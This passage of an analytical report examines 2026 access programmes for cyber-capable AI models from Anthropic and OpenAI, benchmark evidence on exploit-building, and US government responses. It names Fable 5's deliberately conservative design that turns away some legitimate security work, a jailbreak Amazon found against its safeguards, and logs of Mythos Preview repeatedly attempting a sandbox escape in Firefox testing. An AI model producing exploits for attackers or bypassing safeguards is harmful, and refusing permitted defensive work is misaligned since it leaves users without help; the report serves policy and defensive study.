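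Under OpenAI's plan, a user's level of access depended on "trust, mission need, and defensive impact". Objective checks such as identity verification can't measure mission need, so someone has to judge it. OpenAI would give priority to organisations that protect thousands or millions of others, starting with finance. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names the first 17 organisations to sign up. Eight are banks or investment firms, five were also Glasswing launch partners, and none is a hospital or a utility.

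On 7 May OpenAI added GPT-5.5-Cyber. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) presents it as the top of three access levels and compares how each handles a request for a demonstration exploit for a published flaw. With the default safeguards, GPT-5.5 declined and offered to help find affected software. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit but would not run it against a live system. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber would do that, and OpenAI offered this model as a limited preview to defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI recommended the middle level for most security teams and still blocked malicious requests there, as it had since February. From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to use a phishing-resistant login method.

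OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than the ordinary GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. OpenAI was therefore limiting who could use abilities that its public model already had, while Anthropic was limiting access to the abilities themselves. This makes OpenAI's larger access numbers weaker evidence of either generosity or risk.

The difference narrowed on 22 June, when OpenAI launched a more capable version as part of Daybreak, its collection of security tools, models and partnerships. In a test, this version turned known flaws into working exploits 39.5% of the time, against about 26% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI also shifted its emphasis to patching, which it now considered the bottleneck. "Vulnerability reports, on their own, do not protect anyone", it wrote in *Daybreak* (2026). Anthropic had reached the same conclusion a month earlier.

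### Who got in

By late June the two programmes compared as follows:

| | Anthropic's Project Glasswing | OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses | Anthropic picks organisations whose software matters to very large numbers of people | OpenAI sets criteria that anyone may try to meet, but selects users for the top level |
| How many | About 50 at first, and about 150 more from 2 June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams by its April plan, with fewer at the top level |
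| What the company checks | The damage an attack on the organisation's code could do, and the organisation's own security | Identity, account security, the purpose of the work, and later use of the model |
| Who has difficulty | Small organisations and independent researchers | Small organisations without staff to use a model, and anyone who needs the top level but lacks the standing to get it |

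In April, both programmes included few hospitals or utilities. Anthropic's June expansion added organisations in power, water and healthcare. For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. That standard is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but a town's water company will never meet it. OpenAI acknowledged in its action plan that many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run these models themselves, and intended to reach them through security contractors, large vendors and government-supported programmes.

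Foreign governments had to wait as well. The first Glasswing partners were mostly large American firms, and the June group came from more than 15 countries. OpenAI gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to the British and American government institutes that test AI models, and briefed the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By late June, OpenAI had trusted-access partnerships with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and EU institutions.

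Independent researchers could get access more easily from OpenAI, which let individuals verify themselves. Anthropic let maintainers of open-source software apply for access to Mythos Preview, but freelance researchers had no comparable route. By May they could apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which lifted some safeguards on the company's public models. Carlini and colleagues advised everyone else to start practising with the public models right away, since organisations take time to learn such tools. Those models could already find hundreds of flaws in software that nobody had yet searched with AI.

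In June, one week after writing that it had yet to develop the safeguards for a general release, Anthropic announced a public model of the Mythos class called Fable 5. Fable 5 sent some risky requests to the weaker Opus 4.8 instead of answering them. The company told Axios that it was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 would turn away some legitimate security work. That may explain the sudden change, because a safeguard is much easier to build if it doesn't have to distinguish defenders from attackers. Approved users could upgrade to Mythos 5. Nine weeks after Glasswing began, Anthropic therefore had an arrangement similar to OpenAI's, with a restricted model for everyone and a freer one for people it trusted.

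### The gatekeeper objection

Both companies sell the strongest security tools and decide who may use them. Axios reported that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview while the company prepared a formal application programme with no announced date. Selective access let both companies make money from dangerous abilities while keeping those abilities from criminals, at a time when both were considering selling shares to the public. Several of Glasswing's launch partners sell security products, so Anthropic's choice of partners also gave some firms an advantage over their competitors.

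Some critics thought this was the purpose. In July, the Washington Examiner's *Security expert* (2026) reported a technology insider's charge that Anthropic's warnings were hype designed to help it corner the market. Restricting a product also means giving up sales, so the motive is hard to establish from outside. But the objection doesn't depend on bad faith, because a company that sincerely wants to protect the public can still favour large customers and applicants it already knows, and those it turns down cannot appeal to voters or a regulator.

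Concentrating these capabilities in private companies creates other problems. In April, Platformer quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now had powerful zero-day exploits for almost every well-known software project. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, added that this made the model's weights much more attractive to thieves. The concentration also reversed the usual relationship between companies and the state. Government agencies that wanted GPT-5.4-Cyber went through the same vetting as commercial customers, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). Anthropic had briefed civilian agencies about Mythos Preview but would not say whether it had briefed the Pentagon, with which it was in a legal dispute.

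OpenAI replied that clear criteria and automated checks would remove arbitrary choice from the process. This addresses favouritism better than it addresses OpenAI's power over access, because OpenAI writes the criteria. Under its action plan, it can also cut quotas, lower a user's level or withdraw access if the risk increases. It needs those powers to stop misuse, but a security team that builds its work around the model depends on how the company uses them.

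Anthropic presented its role as temporary. In April it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be the best home for such projects. In June it estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. An independent body would address the objection more directly than anything OpenAI proposed, but Anthropic gave no timetable for creating one. It chose the June partners itself after consulting existing partners, the security industry and the US government.

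### Access without the means to use it

For many defenders, access to the models would not have helped much. Ee and Kraprayoon focused on hospitals, utilities and port authorities that run important systems on small security budgets, which they call "trailing-edge organizations". These organizations have survived partly because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If AI makes attacks easy, they lose that protection. The market is unlikely to solve this, because security vendors have little incentive to build products for small customers with unusual equipment, AI developers don't know the equipment, and banks can outbid these organizations for security staff.

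Ee and Kraprayoon compared restricted access to a lockdown, which saves lives if people use the time to vaccinate. China kept Covid-19 largely out for two years, but many elderly people remained unvaccinated, and a wave of deaths followed when the restrictions ended. A society that restricts AI models without repairing its computer systems could face a wave of cyberattacks when the restrictions fail.

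Their remedy begins with deciding whom to help first. A government could start with service providers that protect many customers at once, or with the systems whose failure would do the most harm, considering how long each would take to recover. A power grid with good fail-safes may be back within hours, while a damaged water plant could take days. National laboratories could then test defensive tools on digital copies of control systems, so that a mistake would not shut down a real plant, and operators could say what needed changing. ARPA-H, a US health research agency, was already putting more than $40 million into tools for finding and patching flaws in hospital equipment.

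Glasswing's repair figures support Ee and Kraprayoon's diagnosis, since a huge increase in the number of vulnerabilities found led to only a small number of open-source fixes. But they write that training skilled staff could take years and that operators should come to trust automated tools gradually, while they put open-weight models only about eight months behind the frontier. Much of their programme would therefore take effect after the head start had ended. It would still be useful, because hospitals keep old equipment for a long time, but within those eight months most of the help would have to come through suppliers and contractors that operators already use.

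Both companies were moving in that direction. Through Daybreak's partner programme, security firms could build GPT-5.5 with trusted access into the products they sell, so a hospital, for example, could benefit without running a model itself. OpenAI also paid security researchers to work with more than 30 open-source projects and to check reports and patches before they reached the maintainers. The first five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of completed patches.

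Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to disclosing them, fixing them and getting the patches installed. In October it offered free scans to open-source projects that signed up. VulnCheck objected that this left maintainers to check the findings, and reported that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities. In their June announcements, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI said how many hospitals or water utilities had fixed anything with its help.

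## April to June 2026: how far did tests bear out the warning?

Anthropic had said it restricted Mythos Preview because the model was skilled at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Outsiders tested that claim throughout the spring, and they often disagreed because some were testing how well the model found vulnerabilities and others how well it exploited them.

A maintainer who knows where a flaw is can often fix it without writing an exploit, but an attacker needs an exploit that works. Schneier, in *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, thought this gave defenders an advantage for the time being, though he expected it to shrink as stronger models reached the public. Evidence about exploits is therefore useful mainly for judging how dangerous the model was, and evidence about finding flaws mainly for judging whether defenders needed this model in particular.

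### Building exploits

In Anthropic's own tests, Mythos Preview produced far more working exploits than an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Carlini and colleagues had given Opus 4.6 a set of flaws in the part of Firefox that runs the code in web pages, and it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts. When they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181.

The writer Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, repeats a security researcher's objection that the Firefox attack needed common security features switched off and built on flaws Opus had already found. Switching off those features does limit what the experiment can predict about an ordinary browser. The reuse of known flaws matters less, since both models worked from the same flaws and only one could exploit them regularly.

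In another internal test, the models attacked about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic graded the worst crash each model could cause from one to five, with five meaning complete control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached grade three once and went no higher. Mythos Preview reached grade five on ten fully patched programs.

In May, the company's tests of its own model gained some outside support. Cheng and colleagues reported the model's results on two new academic benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and on an updated version of SCONE-bench, which Anthropic had helped to create.

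| Test | What the model had to do | Mythos Preview | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build exploits for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs web code in Chrome, with its defences on | Full control of the engine on 21 | No other model managed any in the standard set-up; one managed 2 with its own special tooling |
| ExploitGym | Build exploits for 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and other open-source software within two hours, with key defences off | 157 successes through the intended flaw | Opus 4.6: 15 |
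| SCONE-bench | Find and exploit flaws in 12 smart contracts, programs that hold cryptocurrency, in a simulation | All 12, for a simulated $35 million | About $20 million for the next-best model |

Anthropic ran the Claude models in all three tests, so the results are not fully independent. But researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd designed ExploitBench and checked Anthropic's transcripts, and a program scores the test without human judgement. One of the researchers, Seunghyun Lee, described a case in which Mythos Preview carried out a plan that he and another specialist had once discussed but dismissed as too complex.

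ExploitBench and ExploitGym both give the model a flaw that someone else has already found and fixed, so they measure almost nothing but the ability to build exploits. They are a good test of that ability, which worried Anthropic most, but a poor measure of how often a model could attack software from scratch. ExploitGym estimates that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of takeover the test requires. Counting only those flaws, Mythos Preview's success rate would be about 27% instead of 17%.

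### Attacks on simulated networks

A working exploit may get an intruder into one computer, but taking over a company's network usually requires many more steps. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests how well frontier models can carry out these steps in simulated networks. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and has to reach a distant target without human help.

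AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. On expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

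The network had no security staff and none of the defensive software that companies commonly install, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but AISI could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed to finish "Cooling Tower", a simulation of industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary computer systems around that equipment, so the failure is weak evidence that power stations or factories were safe.

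By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview.

The two versions of Mythos Preview caused much confusion. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a group that tracks AI progress, explains that some testers had received an early version, while Glasswing's partners had the stronger one. People who thought GPT-5.5 equalled Mythos Preview were often right about the early version. Others who thought so were comparing scores on tests that both models had nearly solved.

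AISI also tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, measured by how long a human expert would take. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat the 4.7-month trend. AISI could not say by how much, because its set contained only six tasks of eight hours or more and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. It also did not know whether the two models were a one-off jump or the start of an even faster trend. That question matters more to the urgency argument than either model's score, because a faster trend would bring rival models sooner.

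### Seven months ahead of trend

To estimate the size of the jump, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test exploit-building, into one index. It then compared each model's score with the straight-line trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

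Being seven months ahead of trend means that models would have reached the same score in about November 2026 if progress had continued at its old pace. The interval for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. This broadly matches Anthropic's own forecasts of when rivals would catch up, although the old pace may be too slow a guide, judging by AISI's figures. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were about four months of ordinary progress apart, and their intervals overlap, so the seven months should not be read as Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

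There is good evidence that Mythos Preview was a large advance in building exploits, although the index has weaknesses. Much of the jump comes from four tests (ExploitBench, ExploitGym, SCONE-bench and AISI's networks), and Anthropic ran its own model on three of them. Epoch AI also had to estimate the highest possible score on some tests. But an error large enough to erase the model's lead would have to affect several tests with different designs, one of which comes from a government.

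### What AISLE's small models could do

Nobody had an equally good test of how well models could find vulnerabilities. The best models had already nearly solved every benchmark Epoch AI knew of for finding flaws in source code. The debate therefore relied on demonstrations, counts of flaws and the experience of people who had used the model.

The demonstration that sceptics cited most came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and repairing flaws. For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Stanislav Fort, isolated the code containing vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased and gave it to eight small, cheap models, most of them open-weight. All eight detected a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. The smallest cost 11 cents per million tokens, while Anthropic charged at least $25 per million for Mythos Preview.

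The models did much worse on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview had found in OpenBSD. One model explained it fully and another explained most of it. A third, which had judged the FreeBSD flaw correctly, called the OpenBSD code robust. Fort took this as a sign that skill in security is "jagged", with no model best at everything.

Many people took the FreeBSD result to mean that cheap models could do what Mythos Preview did. Newport, for instance, wrote that all eight models had discovered the same issue. A reader replied under the article that AISLE had turned a messy search with thousands of dead ends into a few clean problems. AISLE had picked out the faulty code, explained its purpose and, in some cases, hinted at the kind of mistake to consider.

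Carlini and colleagues had given Mythos Preview a whole program and asked it, in effect, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then searched different files, running the program to test for suspected flaws, and a final copy checked each report. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. AISLE's test started from the code where that run had found the flaw.

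Searching a whole program also requires a model to recognise safe code. Two days after Anthropic's announcement, AISLE added a test of this because a reader had found that one small model still reported a vulnerability in FreeBSD after it had been repaired. AISLE showed the repaired code to seven models, six of them three times and one once. The models correctly called it safe in 6 of the 19 trials. Only one model was right every time on both the faulty and the repaired code.

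Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw. A model that catches all ten but also flags two thirds of the safe functions will produce about 6,670 reports, or roughly 667 to read for each real flaw. In a real program, the model would probably flag a smaller share of the safe functions, because most code looks less like faulty code than repaired code does. But even if it flagged only one safe function in a hundred, it would produce about a hundred false reports along with the ten correct ones.

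Fort acknowledged most of this. In the tests, the models answered simple questions without tools and could not run the code, and Fort called the results an upper limit on what the same models would achieve in a fully autonomous search. But AISLE argued that a good system narrows the search for the model, and that Anthropic's ranking of files did some of this. Many cheap models searching everywhere, it argued, could then find more vulnerabilities than a single brilliant model that has to guess where to look. AISLE had used various companies' models in this way since mid-2025, and outsiders had confirmed more than 180 of the vulnerabilities it found.

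The reply is a good argument that the system around a model matters, and AISLE's record shows that defenders could find serious flaws before Mythos Preview existed. But the reply does not show that the small models in the test could find the showcased flaws on their own, because AISLE had not yet made them search for any. AISLE also has a commercial interest in customers concluding that they should pay for the system and not worry about the model.

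The two companies disagreed less about exploits than the public argument suggested. None of the small models found the method that Mythos Preview had used to overcome the main obstacle in attacking FreeBSD. Some proposed other methods, but AISLE did not try them. Fort thought that models like Mythos Preview stood apart in this kind of creative engineering, and that defenders needed it less often than attackers did.

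### Firefox and curl

Companies with access to Mythos Preview reported many more flaws. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities that 21 notable organisations had published. The total was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

Spending on the search for flaws rose around the same time, so the timing alone doesn't show how much the model contributed. Anthropic was giving its partners free credits, and OpenAI was funding similar work. A company that had spent as much on an older model might also have found many flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* found a rise in disclosures by firms with early access, but early access usually came with credits, so the rise could reflect the model, the extra spending or both. Isolating the model's contribution would require testing an old model and a new one on the same code with the same budget.

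The Firefox results come closer to such a comparison but still fall short of it. Mozilla, the browser's maker, fixed 22 security flaws after a search with Opus 4.6 and then 271 after its first evaluation of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of the 271 as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. In a typical month of 2025, Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security flaws from all sources. In April 2026 it fixed 423, and more than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

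Between the two searches, however, Mozilla built its own system for directing the models. The system could run many copies of a model at once, each assigned to one file, and it required a test that staff could repeat for each suspected flaw. Mozilla had already found an "impressive amount" of flaws with this system and Opus 4.6 before it switched models. It credited the improvement to both the models and the system, so the rise from 22 to 271 overstates what the new model achieved alone.

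In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla judged Mythos Preview as capable as the world's best security researchers. Mozilla had not seen the model find any flaw that an elite human could not have found. That supports Anthropic's comparison with skilled humans, at least for finding flaws, but it also means the model's advantage lay in speed and volume, since a few human experts can search only a small part of a browser at a time.

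Mythos Preview found much less in curl. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Daniel Stenberg (2026) describes a report sent to curl's security team that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities in about 178,000 lines of code. After several hours' work, the team accepted one, of low severity. Three of the others were false alarms about documented behaviour, and the last was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty bugs without labelling them vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false alarms.

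Stenberg, curl's lead developer, saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was any more advanced at finding flaws than earlier tools. But curl was an unusually hard test. Developers had checked it with automated tools for years, and over the previous eight to ten months AISLE's system, OpenAI's Codex Security and another AI tool had prompted between 200 and 300 fixes. Stenberg noted that the first tools had more bugs to find, and easier ones, and that the model might do better on other software.

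Mythos Preview's result looked worse within weeks, when others found real flaws in curl that its scan had missed. SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* (2026) reports that curl's next release fixed 18 vulnerabilities, four of medium severity and 14 of low. One had been in the code since 2001, so it was there when Mythos Preview searched. AISLE's system found six vulnerabilities in curl in 2026, including that one. The Mythos scan was a single first attempt that someone else ran for the project, and a longer search might have found more.

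The Firefox and curl results conflict less than the totals suggest, because a browser is far larger and more complicated than a data-transfer tool, and other AI systems had already searched curl thoroughly. Both results fit Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview was very good at finding vulnerabilities but that earlier models were already good at it. Epoch AI thought the new model's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement about which flaws were serious.

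Those advantages are linked to Mythos Preview's skill with exploits, the more dangerous part of its ability. A model that can build a working attack can show that a flaw is real, which saves a maintainer hours of checking. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks also found that Mythos Preview could combine several minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which minor flaws to fix. Still, the evidence suggests that in most first searches of unchecked code, a public model in a well-built system would have found many flaws.

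### The missing false-alarm rate

Critics also doubted Anthropic's numbers. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos* notes that the model's 244-page safety report contains no count of zero-days, no list of catalogued flaws and no false-positive rate (the share of reports that turn out to be wrong). The claim of "thousands" of vulnerabilities appeared only in Anthropic's announcements. The complaint was fair, because without a false-positive rate, a large number of findings may mean only that the model raises many alarms.

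When Anthropic announced the model, the best evidence it could offer was that outside contractors had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that some of their claims would be difficult to verify until the flaws were patched.

The May update gave the rate that had been missing, reporting that about nine in ten of the checked flaws were real. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes flyingpenguin, noted that people had checked only about 8% of all 23,019 findings, so the larger totals were still the model's estimates. Anthropic expected the number of flaws the model rated serious to fall from 6,202 to nearly 3,900 at the rate seen so far.

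Claude's severity ratings held up less well once maintainers judged them. Garrity looked at findings in Anthropic's public ledger that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Maintainers are more likely to know whether an outsider can reach the faulty code, so their ratings probably deserve more weight.

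Garrity also doubted that nine in ten findings were real, because the ledger listed 245 as withdrawn and only 202 as fixed. This argument is weaker, because the ledger does not show how many of the withdrawn findings were false, and about 2,100 more were still waiting for a fix. The figures support a narrower criticism, that the model usually found real defects but often exaggerated how much they mattered.

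### Publicity and danger

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", and several well-known commentators agreed, at least in part. Newport argued that people should almost entirely discount AI companies' claims until someone could check them independently. He noted that Anthropic had already credited Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 zero-days, and that Mythos Preview had raised the score on a well-known benchmark from 66.6% to 83.1%, which he considered solid but incremental progress.

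The benchmark supports this less strongly than it appears to. A rise from 66.6% to 83.1% cuts failures roughly in half, and scores near the top of a test have little room to rise. On the harder tests that became available in May, the two models differed tenfold. Newport wrote before those results existed, so it was reasonable to demand independent checks, but the checks then went against the conclusion about exploits.

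In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Gary Marcus thought the model was probably not as bad as Anthropic claimed, though he had not been able to try it. He recommended a critical thread by Heidy Khlaaf, an expert in AI and cybersecurity. He still praised Anthropic for holding the model back, and argued that the public should not have to depend on the judgement of chief executives, whether or not the model was as frightening as it sounded. A friend had told him that outsiders could not tell real concern from fear used as marketing, and Marcus saw that as a reason for government oversight.

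Readers who quoted only half of Schneier's view also misrepresented him. On 13 April he called the launch "very much a PR play" and complained that reporters were repeating Anthropic's claims uncritically. In the same post he wrote that the models built effective exploits without human help, that everyone panicking was right about the problem, and that the urgency was "greater than ever". He was unsure only whether the big change had just happened, had happened six months earlier or would happen six months later.

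Schneier kept both parts of this view in his later posts. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, called the number extraordinary and thought the technology would favour defenders if they could get patches to users quickly. After the May update, he called Glasswing a "fantastic PR move" and flatly denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. That denial is too strong, given what Epoch AI found about false alarms, but it concerns only finding flaws, and he had never disputed the advance in exploits.

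Anthropic's interest in publicity is a reason to distrust claims that only Anthropic could check, such as the thousands of unpatched flaws, but it is a weak reason to doubt ExploitBench's scores or AISI's results. Epoch AI considered the sceptics' case at length and concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype" and that wide access to them would probably force defenders to patch much faster.

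### From a test score to a real attack

By June, tests had established that Mythos Preview was far better than earlier models at building exploits. It was still unclear how much the model helped find flaws on a fixed budget, and the tests could not show how many real attacks would follow if criminals had a similar model.

Severity ratings are one reason for caution, because Mozilla rates a flaw as high severity from the way the program crashes and usually does not try to build an exploit. A single such flaw is rarely enough to take over Firefox, because the browser confines each website's code to a restricted area that an intruder must also escape. Mozilla's logs recorded Mythos Preview repeatedly trying and failing to escape by a route that engineers had closed in an earlier redesign. This is direct evidence that good defences can stop even a very capable model.

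The number of flaws in a program is also a poor predictor of attacks on it. Stenberg's project, curl, runs on billions of devices and had published 188 vulnerabilities by May, yet SecurityWeek found no public report of anyone exploiting one in a real attack. Attackers may have kept quiet about a success, but they also have easier ways into most organisations, including stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

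Some sceptics were reassured that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public and no catastrophe had followed. This is some evidence for their view, since GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview in AISI's simulated company network. But GPT-5.5's default safeguards blocked many harmful requests, the model was weaker than the version of Mythos Preview that partners used, and only weeks had passed since its release. The release of an open-weight model of the same strength, without safeguards, would be a much better test.

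AISI avoided predicting attacks from its results, but it thought organisations should act without waiting for certainty. It wrote of a "critical window to build resilience" and recommended ordinary measures such as installing updates, controlling who can log in to what, and keeping records that reveal an intrusion. It also planned to equip its simulated networks with monitoring, defensive software and a live response, so that setting off an alarm would have consequences for a model.

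## June and July 2026: governments act within days and weeks

AISI's advice was for organisations defending their own networks. In June the US government began acting on similar reasoning, with far greater powers. In just over five weeks it told federal agencies to patch faster, forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third. Officials had worked on some of these decisions for weeks, but they made the most drastic one in about a day.

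### The executive order of 2 June

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. It gives officials 30 days for most of the work on defence and 60 days to set up a process for new models.

Under the first part, the Department of Homeland Security had to help agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The order names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, defenders that both companies' programmes had mostly missed in April. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators to coordinate the search for flaws, check the findings and decide which patches to release first. This could spare maintainers duplicate reports. An executive order cannot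 create new funding, and this one only directed the budget office to check whether existing grant programmes had money for AI tools that find flaws.

The second part of the order covers new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of cyber skills to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days and work with it to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. Some summaries, including one by the law firm King & Spalding, describe this as 30 days before public release. In the order itself, the period comes before the developer shares the model with other trusted partners. The public would therefore also wait through the partners' early access, and the order sets no limit on how long that lasts. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some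 in the industry wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026).

The order also says that nothing in its section on new models authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing one. But the government keeps any powers it has under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of these ten days later.

The White House gave its reasons in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It argued that more capable AI creates security problems that agencies and companies have to solve together, and said the government wanted "the best and safest tech" in use quickly. In a social media post quoted by King & Spalding, the White House rejected oversight of AI models as overreach that would chill free speech and innovation.

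Neither document estimates when attackers will catch up. The order relies on the claims that defenders can have the ability first and can use the time for repairs. If agencies carried it out as written, defenders, especially small ones, would have more capability.

### Three days to patch

The order called for new directives on federal cybersecurity, and the first came eight days later from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian government networks. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) requires agencies to ask four questions about each flaw:

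- Can anyone reach the affected system from the public internet?
- Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to be using?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Would the attacker gain total control of the system or only partial control?

A flaw that meets all four criteria has to be fixed within three days, including weekends. *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補* (陳, 2026), published on the Taiwanese site iThome, explains that the same deadline applies to a flaw that meets only three if attackers are already using it on an exposed system and can either automate the attack or take full control. An agency that cannot patch in time may switch the system off or take it off the internet. CISA previously gave agencies 14 to 21 days for most flaws on its list.

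For the most urgent flaws, agencies must also check whether an intruder got in before they installed the patch, since patching doesn't remove someone who is already inside. They must also track which of their systems are exposed and confirm the list of internet addresses every quarter, according to CISA (2026). Without this tracking, an agency may not know that a server is public and that the three-day deadline has started.

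In return, agencies can put off much of their other patching. At one large agency CISA studied, only 1% of flaws fell into the three-day group and 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. CISA discussed the new deadlines with some agencies beforehand, and it gave all agencies 60 days to revise their procedures and 180 days, until 7 December, to meet the deadlines routinely.

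Tod Beardsley, who once ran CISA's list of exploited flaws, expected three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubted that more than a hundred agencies could meet them. His doubt is reasonable, since organisations took a median of 43 days in 2025 to fully repair flaws on the list. On Tuesday 27 October, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* that CISA had set an even shorter deadline for flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on.

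CISA explained the measure cautiously, writing that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow" the time between a patch and an attack. Anthropic's tests of how quickly Mythos Preview could turn patches into exploits support that concern. Of the government measures that summer, CISA's dealt most directly with how quickly flaws are repaired, the weakest part of the urgency argument. But it gave agencies no new tools, and it does not bind hospitals, utilities or private companies.

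### How Fable 5 went offline

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 and gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few Glasswing partners. Two days later Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that Amazon's researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Jassy stressed that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every frontier model, Fortune (2026) reported.

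At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not describe. A written order from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

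Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce had often sent such letters to chip makers selling to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that this letter's breadth was unprecedented because it covered foreign nationals everywhere, including inside the United States.

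The letter cited two legal powers, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* One is a regulation on exports that could help military intelligence services in countries such as Russia and China. The other is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the second power before.

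The essay questions whether either power authorizes the order. A user of Fable 5 sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, but never receives the model's weights or code. Commerce had treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can train its own model on enough of those answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. On 23 June, the company Legion Legaltech sued to challenge the order.

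The order covered only foreigners, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Anthropic cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An American bank's account, for example, may be used by a Canadian engineer. Because Lutnick was threatening criminal penalties, the only safe course was to switch the models off.

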